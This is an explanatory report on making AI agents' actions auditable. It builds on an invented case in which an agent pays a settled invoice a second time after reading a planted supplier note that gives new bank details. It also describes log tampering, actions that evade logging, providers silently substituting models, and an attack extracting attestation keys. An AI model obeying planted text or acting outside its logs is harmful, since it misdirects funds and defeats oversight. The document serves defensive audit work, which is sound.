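Several of these items are easy to record badly. A model's product name does not identify its version. The record of an approval needs to include a copy of what the approver saw. If the screen showed only an invoice number and an amount, a click on "approve" would not mean the approver had accepted a new bank account.

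Links between agents tend to disappear because of how access control works. A person may instruct a planning agent, which passes the work to a second agent, which calls a tool that starts a third. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing access-control systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. A log that relies on them would identify the agent that made a payment but not whoever asked for it.

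### A record of the 17 March payment

For the twice-paid invoice, a sufficient record could be quite short. The details below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Start of run | 17 March, 09:14 UTC, by the daily job "pay open invoices"; no other agent involved |
| Model | The version installed on 10 March, as the provider identified it in its response |
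| Configuration | System prompt 12; temperature 0 |
| Permissions | Payments up to €25,000 to any account without approval |
| Memory | No entry about this supplier |
| Retrieved documents | Invoice 4471 for €18,600; the supplier's file, with the note of 12 March: "Our bank details have changed. Please resend anything outstanding to the account ending 902." |
| First tool call | Look up payments for invoice 4471. Result: paid on 3 March, settled |
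| Second tool call | Pay €18,600 for invoice 4471 to the account ending 902. Result: accepted |
| Approval | None required, none given |

The result of the first tool call shows that the agent was not retrying a failed payment. The permissions show that there were no controls on new accounts. An investigator cannot tell from the record alone whether the note or the update caused the second payment, but it contains enough to compare the old and new versions with and without the note.

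Now suppose that the software never stored the supplier's file as the model received it. Two different histories then fit everything that remains:

- The file asked the agent to resend outstanding payments, and either version of the model would have paid again.
- The file gave only the new bank details, and the new version paid a settled invoice that the old version would have left alone.

In both histories, the model is the new version, the lookup returns "settled", and the money goes to the account ending 902. The account number shows that the new details reached the agent somehow, but not what else the text said. Reading the supplier's file now would not establish what the agent read, because whoever planted the note may have since edited or deleted it. Without the exact text, the investigator also can't run the comparison.

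### What investigators could recover from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw shows how much of such a record an agent may leave even when nobody has planned for an investigation. They installed the assistant on a virtual Linux machine, had it perform one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. Comparing successive copies let them link each changed file to the action that changed it. They also read the program's source code to find where it stores data. This was a laboratory experiment with known inputs, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

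Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The richest files were the session transcripts, which contained the user's messages, the reasoning text that the provider had sent, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. Each result repeated the identifier of its call, so the two could be matched reliably. The transcripts also recorded mid-session changes of model. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript. Backups of the configuration file showed approximately what the settings were on a given date, and separate files listed scheduled jobs.

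To trace an action to its origin, an investigator starts from the tool call and reads backwards to the user message, memory entry or scheduled job that led to it. Messages from the Telegram app carried the sender's name and account number. Delegated work was easier to misread, because a subagent's transcript labeled its instructions as coming from a "user" even though the main agent had written them. Only the session identifiers linked the subagent's session to the main agent's. An investigator who read only that transcript could blame a person for something no person had asked for.

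Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes of autonomy:

1. The user directly instructed the action.
2. The agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
3. The agent initiated it.
4. The evidence does not settle the matter.

They do not test whether different investigators would classify the same action the same way. The classes also fit the invoice case poorly. If the agent paid because of the note, the instruction came from an outsider's document, which is neither a user's request nor the agent's own initiative. A class for third-party instructions would help, because planted text is one of the main things investigators must look for.

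OpenClaw does not keep the assembled prompt, and its session files lacked the full descriptions of the tools offered to the model. Runtime logs contained snapshots of the available tools, but the program deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts. Investigators may then also lose a way to check the transcripts, since a tool call that appears only in the log suggests that somebody has altered the transcript. The transcripts also did not record edits that a person made directly to a memory file.

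Whether the supplier's note would survive in a system like this depends on how it reached the model. If the agent opened the supplier's file with a tool, the transcript would contain the text as the tool's result. If the software inserted the file into the prompt automatically, the text might exist only in the current version of the file.

Other agent software may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents. That study had recovered no reasoning text and no structured record of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging, and the earlier investigators had not treated reasoning text and tool-call records as separate kinds of evidence to look for.

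### Logging inside the agent or at a gateway

OpenClaw writes its own records, so a fault in the agent can also damage the evidence of the fault. The alternative is to log at a gateway, a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. A gateway can sit between the agent and its tools or between the agent and the model, and its position affects what evidence it produces.

| Where the logging happens | What it can capture | What it can miss |
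|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Assembled prompt, memory, reasoning text, approvals | Anything that a faulty or compromised agent fails to write |
| Between agent and tools | Exact action, permission decision, tool's result | The prompt and everything else that led to the action |
| Between agent and model | Prompt as sent, output as received, model identifier | What the tools actually did, and anything the provider adds to the prompt |

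*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design for a gateway in front of the tools. The gateway first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two requests with the same meaning look identical. It then checks the action against the company's policy and the current state of the system, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. It records the decision, and the tool carries out the action only if it receives a signed permission for that exact action.

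In Fatmi's example, the record contains the time, the decision, the policy version and three hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice it changes if the data changes. One hash identifies the action, another the state of the system, and the third the previous record. On a single workstation, writing a record took a median of 0.71 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 3.18 milliseconds. The whole check took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

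Faramesh deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning. For the 17 March payment, it would show that the gateway had permitted a transfer to the account ending 902 under a particular policy, but not that the agent had read the note. In a test with a million copies of one request, no action ran twice. But the gateway recognises duplicates by the hash of the action, and changing the bank account changes the hash, so the second payment would have counted as a new action.

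A gateway's log is complete only if no action can bypass the gateway. Fatmi reports that none of the tens of thousands of attempts to bypass Faramesh succeeded. But he also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by his definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permission. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. The two results are hard to reconcile, and a company would need to see the cases that ran without a valid permission before relying on the log as a full list of payments.

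The company in the invoice case could run a gateway in both positions, since it operates the agent's software and rents the model over a network. Shared identifiers would link each tool call to the model output that triggered it. This setup would protect the evidence from the agent, but the company's staff could still edit the gateway's files unless the company took further measures against alteration.

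#### The proposed IETF format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Either the agent itself or an independent component can write the log. The first version, from March 2026, set no rules on who writes a record or when. The August revision recommends an independent component for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified. For high-risk systems, it also requires a record before any action that moves money, with another expected afterwards. A log written only afterwards can't show that anyone checked a payment before it went out.

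The draft would still leave large gaps in the invoice case. It requires the version of the agent's software but makes the model's identifier optional, so a log could follow the format without revealing the update of 10 March. It also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, which store hashes instead. An investigator can use a prompt's hash to confirm that a candidate text is the one the model received, but not to recover the text. If someone has changed even one character of the supplier's file since the model read it, the hashes will not match. Companies may keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log, and an investigator would need both.

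Sharif's IETF draft is not a standard and will expire on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its cover text says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment.

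Even a finished ISO standard might not guarantee a usable record. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. That draft imposed no fixed structure, and much of the information to be recorded was about errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. The second payment produced no error code because every component reported success.

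### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It mostly specifies what the logs are for, not what they must contain. As VDE explains, the logs have to help identify risks and significant modifications, let the provider monitor the system after release, and let the deployer (the organisation using it) oversee its operation. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

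Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. None of the three articles expressly requires logs to include the full prompt, the model version or a tool call's arguments.

These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Sharif's August draft still gives the old date of 2 August 2026 and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

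Many older systems will remain exempt from the duties for longer. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data that it needs to check compliance, but they cannot retain a prompt that the software has already discarded.

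Paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so these articles would probably not require the purchasing company to log anything, even after December 2027. Its reasons for keeping a record would be practical, such as recovering the money, making an insurance claim or preventing another loss.

### A precedent from the stock market

US share trading has a much more specific rule, which regulators introduced after struggling to reconstruct a crash. On 6 May 2010, share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. Each exchange kept records of its own orders, but the formats differed and the records often did not identify the customer behind an order. Staff at the two federal regulators took almost five months to publish their main reconstruction.

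The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a consolidated audit trail later that month and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule requires brokers and exchanges to report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Common identifiers and synchronised clocks let investigators follow one order from firm to firm. Brokers did not begin reporting until 2020.

Privacy and cost remained in dispute long after the SEC adopted the rule. The agency dropped the collection of Social Security numbers in 2020 and exempted customers' names, addresses and birth years in 2025. That same year, a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the system's costs.

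The SEC could write a fixed list because a share order passes through a small number of well-defined events. An agent's tool calls and approvals resemble those events, so a regulator could probably fix a format for them too. The prompt is harder to standardise because it can contain any text, which also makes it the most sensitive part of the record.

### Completeness against privacy, cost and retention

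Storage is cheap for an agent that works with text. If the purchasing agent made 10,000 payments a year, each needing ten calls to the model with prompts of about 80 kilobytes, storing every prompt in full would take 8 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Agents that process video or run continuously would need far more storage. The company's larger costs would be building the gateways, controlling access to the logs and paying someone to examine them.

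Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping everything. The purchasing agent's prompts would include suppliers' bank details, staff names and whatever else was in their files. Bengio and colleagues note that logs become targets for attackers and need separate protection. A store of every supplier's payment details would be especially useful to someone planning another false change of account.

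Storing only hashes reduces this risk, but by less than Sharif suggests. The draft describes the hash of a record's full content as impossible to reverse, which is reasonable for a long and unpredictable text. But an attacker who knows everything in a payment request except a few digits of the account number can try every possibility until the hash matches. An investigator couldn't recover the supplier's note this way because its text is too unpredictable to guess, so storing only hashes can leave the account number exposed and still lose the most important evidence.

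The right to erasure under EU data protection law creates a similar conflict. Sharif's draft would replace an erased record with a marker that keeps its identifier, timestamp and a hash of the original. The log would remain in order, but if the erased content included the note, the investigator could no longer tell which of the two explanations of the second payment was correct. The right has exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims, so a company can often keep the record of a disputed payment if it notices the dispute before its software deletes the record.

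Six months may be too short for that. A prompt from 17 March could be deleted on 17 September, while an external auditor who starts work after the end of the financial year would first see the duplicate in January. This is why Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems. As a compromise, the purchasing company could reasonably keep full prompts and tool results for a little over a year in a store that few people can open, and keep versions, times and hashes for as long as it keeps its accounts. It should also stop deleting records of a payment as soon as a supplier, the bank or an auditor questions that payment.

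## Showing that the record has not been altered

According to the record of the 17 March payment, the agent could pay up to €25,000 to any account without approval. Whoever set that limit might prefer the record to show a lower one, and the company's staff can edit the gateway's files. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable, though it can't prevent it.

Few agents protect their logs against tampering. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes most agents' logs as simple files that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

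### From one hash to a signed chain

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a record of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same hash. If somebody changes €25,000 to €5,000 in a record, its hash will no longer match the stored one. The software must write every record in the same format, or a harmless difference in the order of fields would look like tampering. However, anyone who can edit the record can usually replace the hash stored beside it.

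A hash chain ties each record to the one before it. If $e_i$ is record number $i$, its hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing record 40 changes $h_{40}$, which then no longer fits the stored $h_{41}$. Removing or swapping records in the middle also breaks the chain.

Someone who holds the whole chain can still rewrite it. If they edit record 40, they can recalculate every later hash in seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer, and the new chain will pass every check. Deleting the newest records is easier, because the shortened chain is valid without recalculating any hashes.

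With digital signatures, the recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not produce one. This keeps outsiders from forging records, but the company holds the private key and can sign a rewritten chain. *Auditable Agents* grades the integrity of records on four levels (none, append-only, chained, signed), so a log could reach the top level even if its operator could still rewrite it.

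In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a partial remedy in which the logging machine derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in on Friday can't forge Thursday's entries. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that the scheme protects only entries made before the break-in. An operator who kept a copy of the first key could also derive all the later ones.

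A commitment held by someone else does restrain the operator. Suppose the operator sends its external auditor the latest hash in the chain on 17 March. It can still rewrite its log the next day, but the new chain will not produce the hash that the auditor holds.

### A tree of hashes

A chain is clumsy to check against such a value. To prove that the auditor's hash covers one record, the company would have to supply every later record up to that hash, or at least a digest of each. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. With eight records the tree looks like this:

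```
                  root
               /        \
          H1234          H5678
          /   \          /   \
       H12     H34    H56     H78
       / \     / \    / \     / \
      H1  H2  H3  H4 H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H6 is the hash of record 6, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together, and so on. Suppose record 6 is the 17 March payment and the auditor already has the root. The company supplies the record and three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The auditor then

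1. hashes the record to get H6,
2. combines H5 with H6 to get H56,
3. combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, and
4. combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the two values match, record 6 was in the tree when the company committed to the root, and nobody has changed it since. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor has seen none of the other seven records, which may contain other suppliers' bank details. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a version in which the software puts one marker byte in front of records and a different one in front of joined hashes, so nobody can pass off a value from inside the tree as a record.

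Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For $n$ records, a proof needs at most

$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, about a million records need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The purchasing agent's 100,000 model calls a year would need 17.

### The outside witness

The root protects the log only if a copy is stored outside the company. A witness is any outside party that stores each root with the time it arrived. The witness does not need to see the records.

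The log's root changes as records are added, so a witness who holds two different roots can use a consistency proof to check that the company only added records and did not change old ones. Suppose the witness has one root from when the log had six records and another from when it had eight. The company supplies the hashes H1234, H56 and H78. Combining H1234 with H56 should give the six-record root. Combining H56 with H78, and then H1234 with the result, should give the eight-record root. If both match, the first six records are the same and in the same order in both versions. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of $n$ records needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for a million records.

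Certificate Transparency uses these proofs across the public web. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the real site. If a certification authority issues one to an impostor, the site's visitors are at risk, so authorities submit certificates to public logs. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject public certificates without such timestamps. Anyone who holds a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot supply one, the log is not working properly. Domain owners can also watch the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs do not prevent bad certificates from being issued.

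A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience, and every proof will succeed within its own version. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work. The obvious one is for the people who rely on a log to compare roots, or for the operator to publish each root where everyone sees the same value.

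The purchasing company could copy the cryptography, but the web's system also relies on browsers rejecting unlogged certificates and on domain owners having a reason to read the logs. A bank will make a payment whether or not anyone has logged it, and nobody outside the company routinely looks for payments that should not be there.

### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines all these steps in a recorder for agents' tool calls. Each record contains the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources and code involved, and who delegated the task. It omits the chain of thought by design. The recorder chains the records, builds a tree for every 100 of them, and links each tree's root to the previous root. It then publishes the linked value on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained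 by many independent computers. The ledger holds only 32-byte hashes, and the company keeps the records.

The three researchers added one layer at a time and timed 10,000 synthetic events on a single computer.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log file | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured records, no protection | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
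| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With chain and tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With chain, tree and signed publication | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

Compared with a plain log, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's abstract describes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as added, but these are totals. The long delays in the last two rows occur on the one event in a hundred that completes a tree. On 38 events from real coding agents, the added delay was about 14 microseconds. Like Faramesh's, these delays are negligible beside the model's response time.

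Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 test transactions and assumed the prices. They also assumed one event a second, so a tree of 100 events fills in 100 seconds, and an intruder has at most that long to alter a record before the root is public. At 100,000 events a year, the purchasing agent takes almost nine hours to fill a tree, which is long enough for an employee to notice a bad payment and alter the record. Publishing every hour would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network at the same prices.

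To test the protection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, missing only those to the final record, which has no later record to check it against. Adding the tree exposed those too. But these edits left the later hashes unchanged, and a competent forger would recompute them. A more realistic test used a second log that was internally consistent but differed from the first from some point onward. The chain and the tree detected none of the ten such forgeries, while comparison with the published roots detected all ten.

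A timestamping service or a public log like those for certificates could serve as the witness instead of a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that either may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on it beforehand, but they see a use for the blockchain where two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. They did not test the alternatives, so their results do not show that the blockchain works better. For the invoice, sending a root to the external auditor and the insurer every hour would probably be enough, provided both kept the roots.

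A published root, like any hash, cannot bring back lost data, so the company also has to preserve the records themselves. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps their full content encrypted in a separate store.

### Records that were false when made

A commitment fixes whatever the recorder wrote, whether or not it was true. If someone tampered with the agent's software so that it logged an approval nobody gave, the false approval would have a valid hash, signature and inclusion proof. A company could also invent a whole log and publish its roots on schedule.

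Early commitment still makes lying harder, because the liar has to know in advance what to lie about. On the evening of 17 March, the people who ran the agent had no idea that anyone would dispute the payment. If a root published that evening covers the permissions line, they did not rewrite the line later to avoid blame. The argument is weaker against an employee who helped plant the note, since that person had a motive from the start. It fails if the company can choose when to publish. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* lists delayed commitment and the selective commitment of harmless records as threats to this kind of evidence, so the witness should have a fixed timetable and raise an alarm when a root is late.

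The source of the record also matters. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. Hardware attestation can provide something like that seal by showing which software wrote the log, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's top evidence grade usually requires it.

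A log can accurately record a false statement. The log of 17 March correctly shows that the model received a note about new bank details, but the note was deliberately false.

### Integrity is not coverage

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its contents, and coverage if it records everything it should. None of the mechanisms described so far provides coverage. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent performs two permitted actions and logs both. In the second, it also performs a forbidden action and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and outside commitments. Any check that uses only the log must therefore return the same result for both histories, so a pass can never establish that every action was permitted.

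*Hearsay* (Dai et al., 2026) reports an experiment on the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Omissions can happen by accident too. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and adds each decision to a hash chain. In one set of five runs, Shaw let the database confirm each entry before writing it to disk, then crashed the database. Across the five runs, the record lost seven decisions that the gateway had already sent out, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

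In its normal setting, the gateway answers only after the entry is safely on disk, and refuses the request if it cannot write the entry. Shaw tested this version with 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no answer without a record. At low load, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. That rate would constrain a large fleet of agents but not a company that makes 10,000 payments a year.

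The log can also include decisions that the requesting program never used. In Shaw's runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the program that requested them, and 4,548 arrived after it would have stopped waiting. An entry showing that a payment was permitted therefore doesn't establish that the payment was made, so an investigator still needs the bank's record.

Numbering the records exposes some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate recorders log an agent's model calls, tool calls, messages, memory changes and delegations, and each recorder numbers its own entries. If entry 212 directly follows entry 210, entry 211 is missing. But numbering can't reveal an action taken through a route that has no recorder, because that action never gets a number.

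A log's operator can also leave records out of search results. If an investigator asks for every record about a supplier and gets ten, an inclusion proof for each shows that all ten are genuine, but not that the log contains no others. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests downloading the whole log and searching it locally, or sending each record to several independent logs so that no single operator can hide it.

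#### What the measurements show

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference between integrity and coverage with figures from *Declared Scope, and a Graded Instrument*, an October 2026 study by Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn. The 82 web addresses that the provider excluded as possibly partial readings come from this study. In 8 of those cases, the instrument had cut off a compressed file at its size limit, and the fragment then expanded beyond that limit. A hash of half a page is valid for that half, and the company could sign it and have it witnessed, but a reader might still take it as evidence about the whole page.

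Hillier also used hashes to find pages that had changed between two readings. Of the 298 changed pages, 294 had exactly the same length as before. A record of lengths alone would have missed nearly 99% of the changes, however well the company protected it. A payment log with amounts but no account numbers would have the same weakness. It would show €18,600 paid to the same supplier on 3 March and 17 March, but not that the second payment went to a different account.

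These are a vendor's figures about its own web records, so they are weak evidence of how often agents' logs are incomplete. But they do show that records can pass every integrity check and still be misleading.

### Declaring what a record covers

Hillier's remedy is a statement of scope, which the fourth step of Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure requires for every record. They keep it separate from the evidence grade because a record can be complete but easy to alter, or tamper-evident but partial. If a record has no such statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that somebody observed.

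For the purchasing agent's payment log, the statement might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Field | Entry for March |
|---|---|
| Did the recording finish? | No. The gateway failed for 20 minutes on 9 March, and payments continued without it |
| Population | The 834 payments that the bank lists for the agent's account |
| Left out, with reasons | Two payments during the failure; one that an employee made by hand |

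The log covers 831 of the 834 payments. An auditor who found no other duplicates in it could say so about those 831, but would have to check the remaining three another way.

*The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)* (Hillier, 2026) turns this idea into a format that software can check. The draft, which expires in February 2027, requires the producer to list every unexamined item with one of eight fixed reasons, such as a technical failure or a policy decision. Reporting only "831 of 834" would fail, because it doesn't show whether the three missing payments have anything in common. A statement that something did not happen must name the population searched. The payment card industry has required similar statements from its security scanners since 2006, so the idea is well established.

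Hillier acknowledges that a statement can follow the format and still be entirely false. The format makes a false statement easier to test, mainly by requiring the producer to say how it counted the population. If the company had counted from its own log, the statement would read "831 payments, none left out", and nothing in it would look wrong. Counting from the bank's list reveals the three missing payments, but would still miss any payment the agent made from an account at another bank.

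## Establishing which model produced the decision

The record of the 17 March payment gives the model version that the provider named in its response. The company cannot check this directly, because it receives text from the provider and never sees the weights. A provider can save money by running a smaller model under the same name, or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

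A claim that "version A ran" also has to be specific. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identity of a model (its weights, architecture and training) from that of an agent, which includes the system prompt, tools and credentials. They add that a model card, a developer's published description of a model, does not prove that the deployed model matches it. A claim that an outsider can test would include a hash of the weights and the number format used to run them.

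An outsider can test which model produced a decision in four main ways: replay the decision, rely on secure hardware, check a cryptographic proof, or have the provider commit to its intermediate results and then re-run a sample of them.

### Replaying the decision

An investigator can replay the recorded prompt on version A and compare the new output with the old one. If the software drew tokens at random, the investigator also needs the seed, the number that determines those draws. The purchasing agent ran at temperature zero, so replaying its decision requires no seed, but rounding could still change the text.

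Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. On a server, results can change with the batch and with the software routines that do the arithmetic, as Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026). They can also change with the type of chip.

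In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The company has since put the slowdown at about 5% in its training runs, though it could be greater for a large provider. With deterministic inference like this, one mismatch in a replay on the same software and type of chip would be strong evidence against the provider's claim.

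For ordinary inference, the comparison has to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same seed. In the toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a draw of 0.45 selected the token whose range was 0.30 to 0.60. If rounding moved those limits by 0.001, the draw would still select that token. A different model might put the limits at 0.25 and 0.40, so the draw would select another token. Rounding can therefore explain an occasional mismatch near a limit, but not a long series of clear mismatches. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original. It requires no extra work from the provider, since the evidence is the output itself.

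*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal activations during the original run. The slightest rounding difference would completely change an ordinary hash, so TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which changes only a little when the activations do. The checker can therefore accept small differences and reject large ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

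Both methods require access to the model's weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, the sampling seed, or the full context, which may include a hidden system prompt. The provider, or a third party it trusts with the weights, then has to run the replay. The company can also send its stored prompt through the provider's ordinary paid interface, but it has to trust the provider about which version answers.

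### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips that provide attestation can set up an enclave, a sealed area designed to prevent even the machine's administrator from reading or altering it. The chip hashes the code as it loads. That code then hashes the weights, the prompt and the output, and the chip's security system signs all the hashes with a protected key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected values.

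In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety tests on a model inside an enclave, then attests that later answers come from the same model. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use it in court after an accident to show that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, without a graphics chip.

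| | Enclave | Same processors, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

At the prices in the paper's table, using the enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for ordinary processors without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as 5 times on graphics chips that support enclaves.

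*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. For each application, the system would sign a bundle containing the time, the scores, a report of any hidden instructions found in the file, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the model and the scoring rubric. Applicants could check that the agency used the declared model without seeing the model itself. A similar bundle for 17 March would show whether the supplier's file had changed between arriving and reaching the model. Bicakci has not built the system, but notes that Microsoft already sells inference in enclaves with a published list of approved models and system prompts.

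Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the manufacturer, and often the cloud company too. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee for its H100 chip. This matters for an audit because the provider under suspicion may own the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. In Anthropic's 2025 sketch of confidential inference, a keyserver controls which machines may decrypt data, so trust ultimately rests on whoever runs the keyserver. Anthropic was considering letting other organisations run their own keyservers.

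The purchasing company could attest only the part of the system it ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran OpenClaw in an enclave and reached the model through OpenAI's interface. The attestation showed which code called the interface, but not which weights OpenAI used to answer. The enclave added 25% to 38% to response times and cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though still only $0.19.

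### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that committed weights produced a given output from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. The verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, not the provider or a chip manufacturer.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. To check a claimed product $C = AB$, a verifier can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

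$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this takes about $n^2$ steps, compared with $n^3$ for the usual way of multiplying them. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and the entries of $r$ are random, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Current systems use more elaborate tests of the same kind. The prover first commits to every intermediate number, and a hash of the commitments then supplies the random choices, so the prover cannot know them in advance.

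The time and hardware needed for these proofs have fallen quickly. In April 2026 Bicakci considered them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. In September *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported that proving 16 tokens of context took 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors, for GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters. In November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which produces proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Solberg and Song published their systems the same month.

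| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
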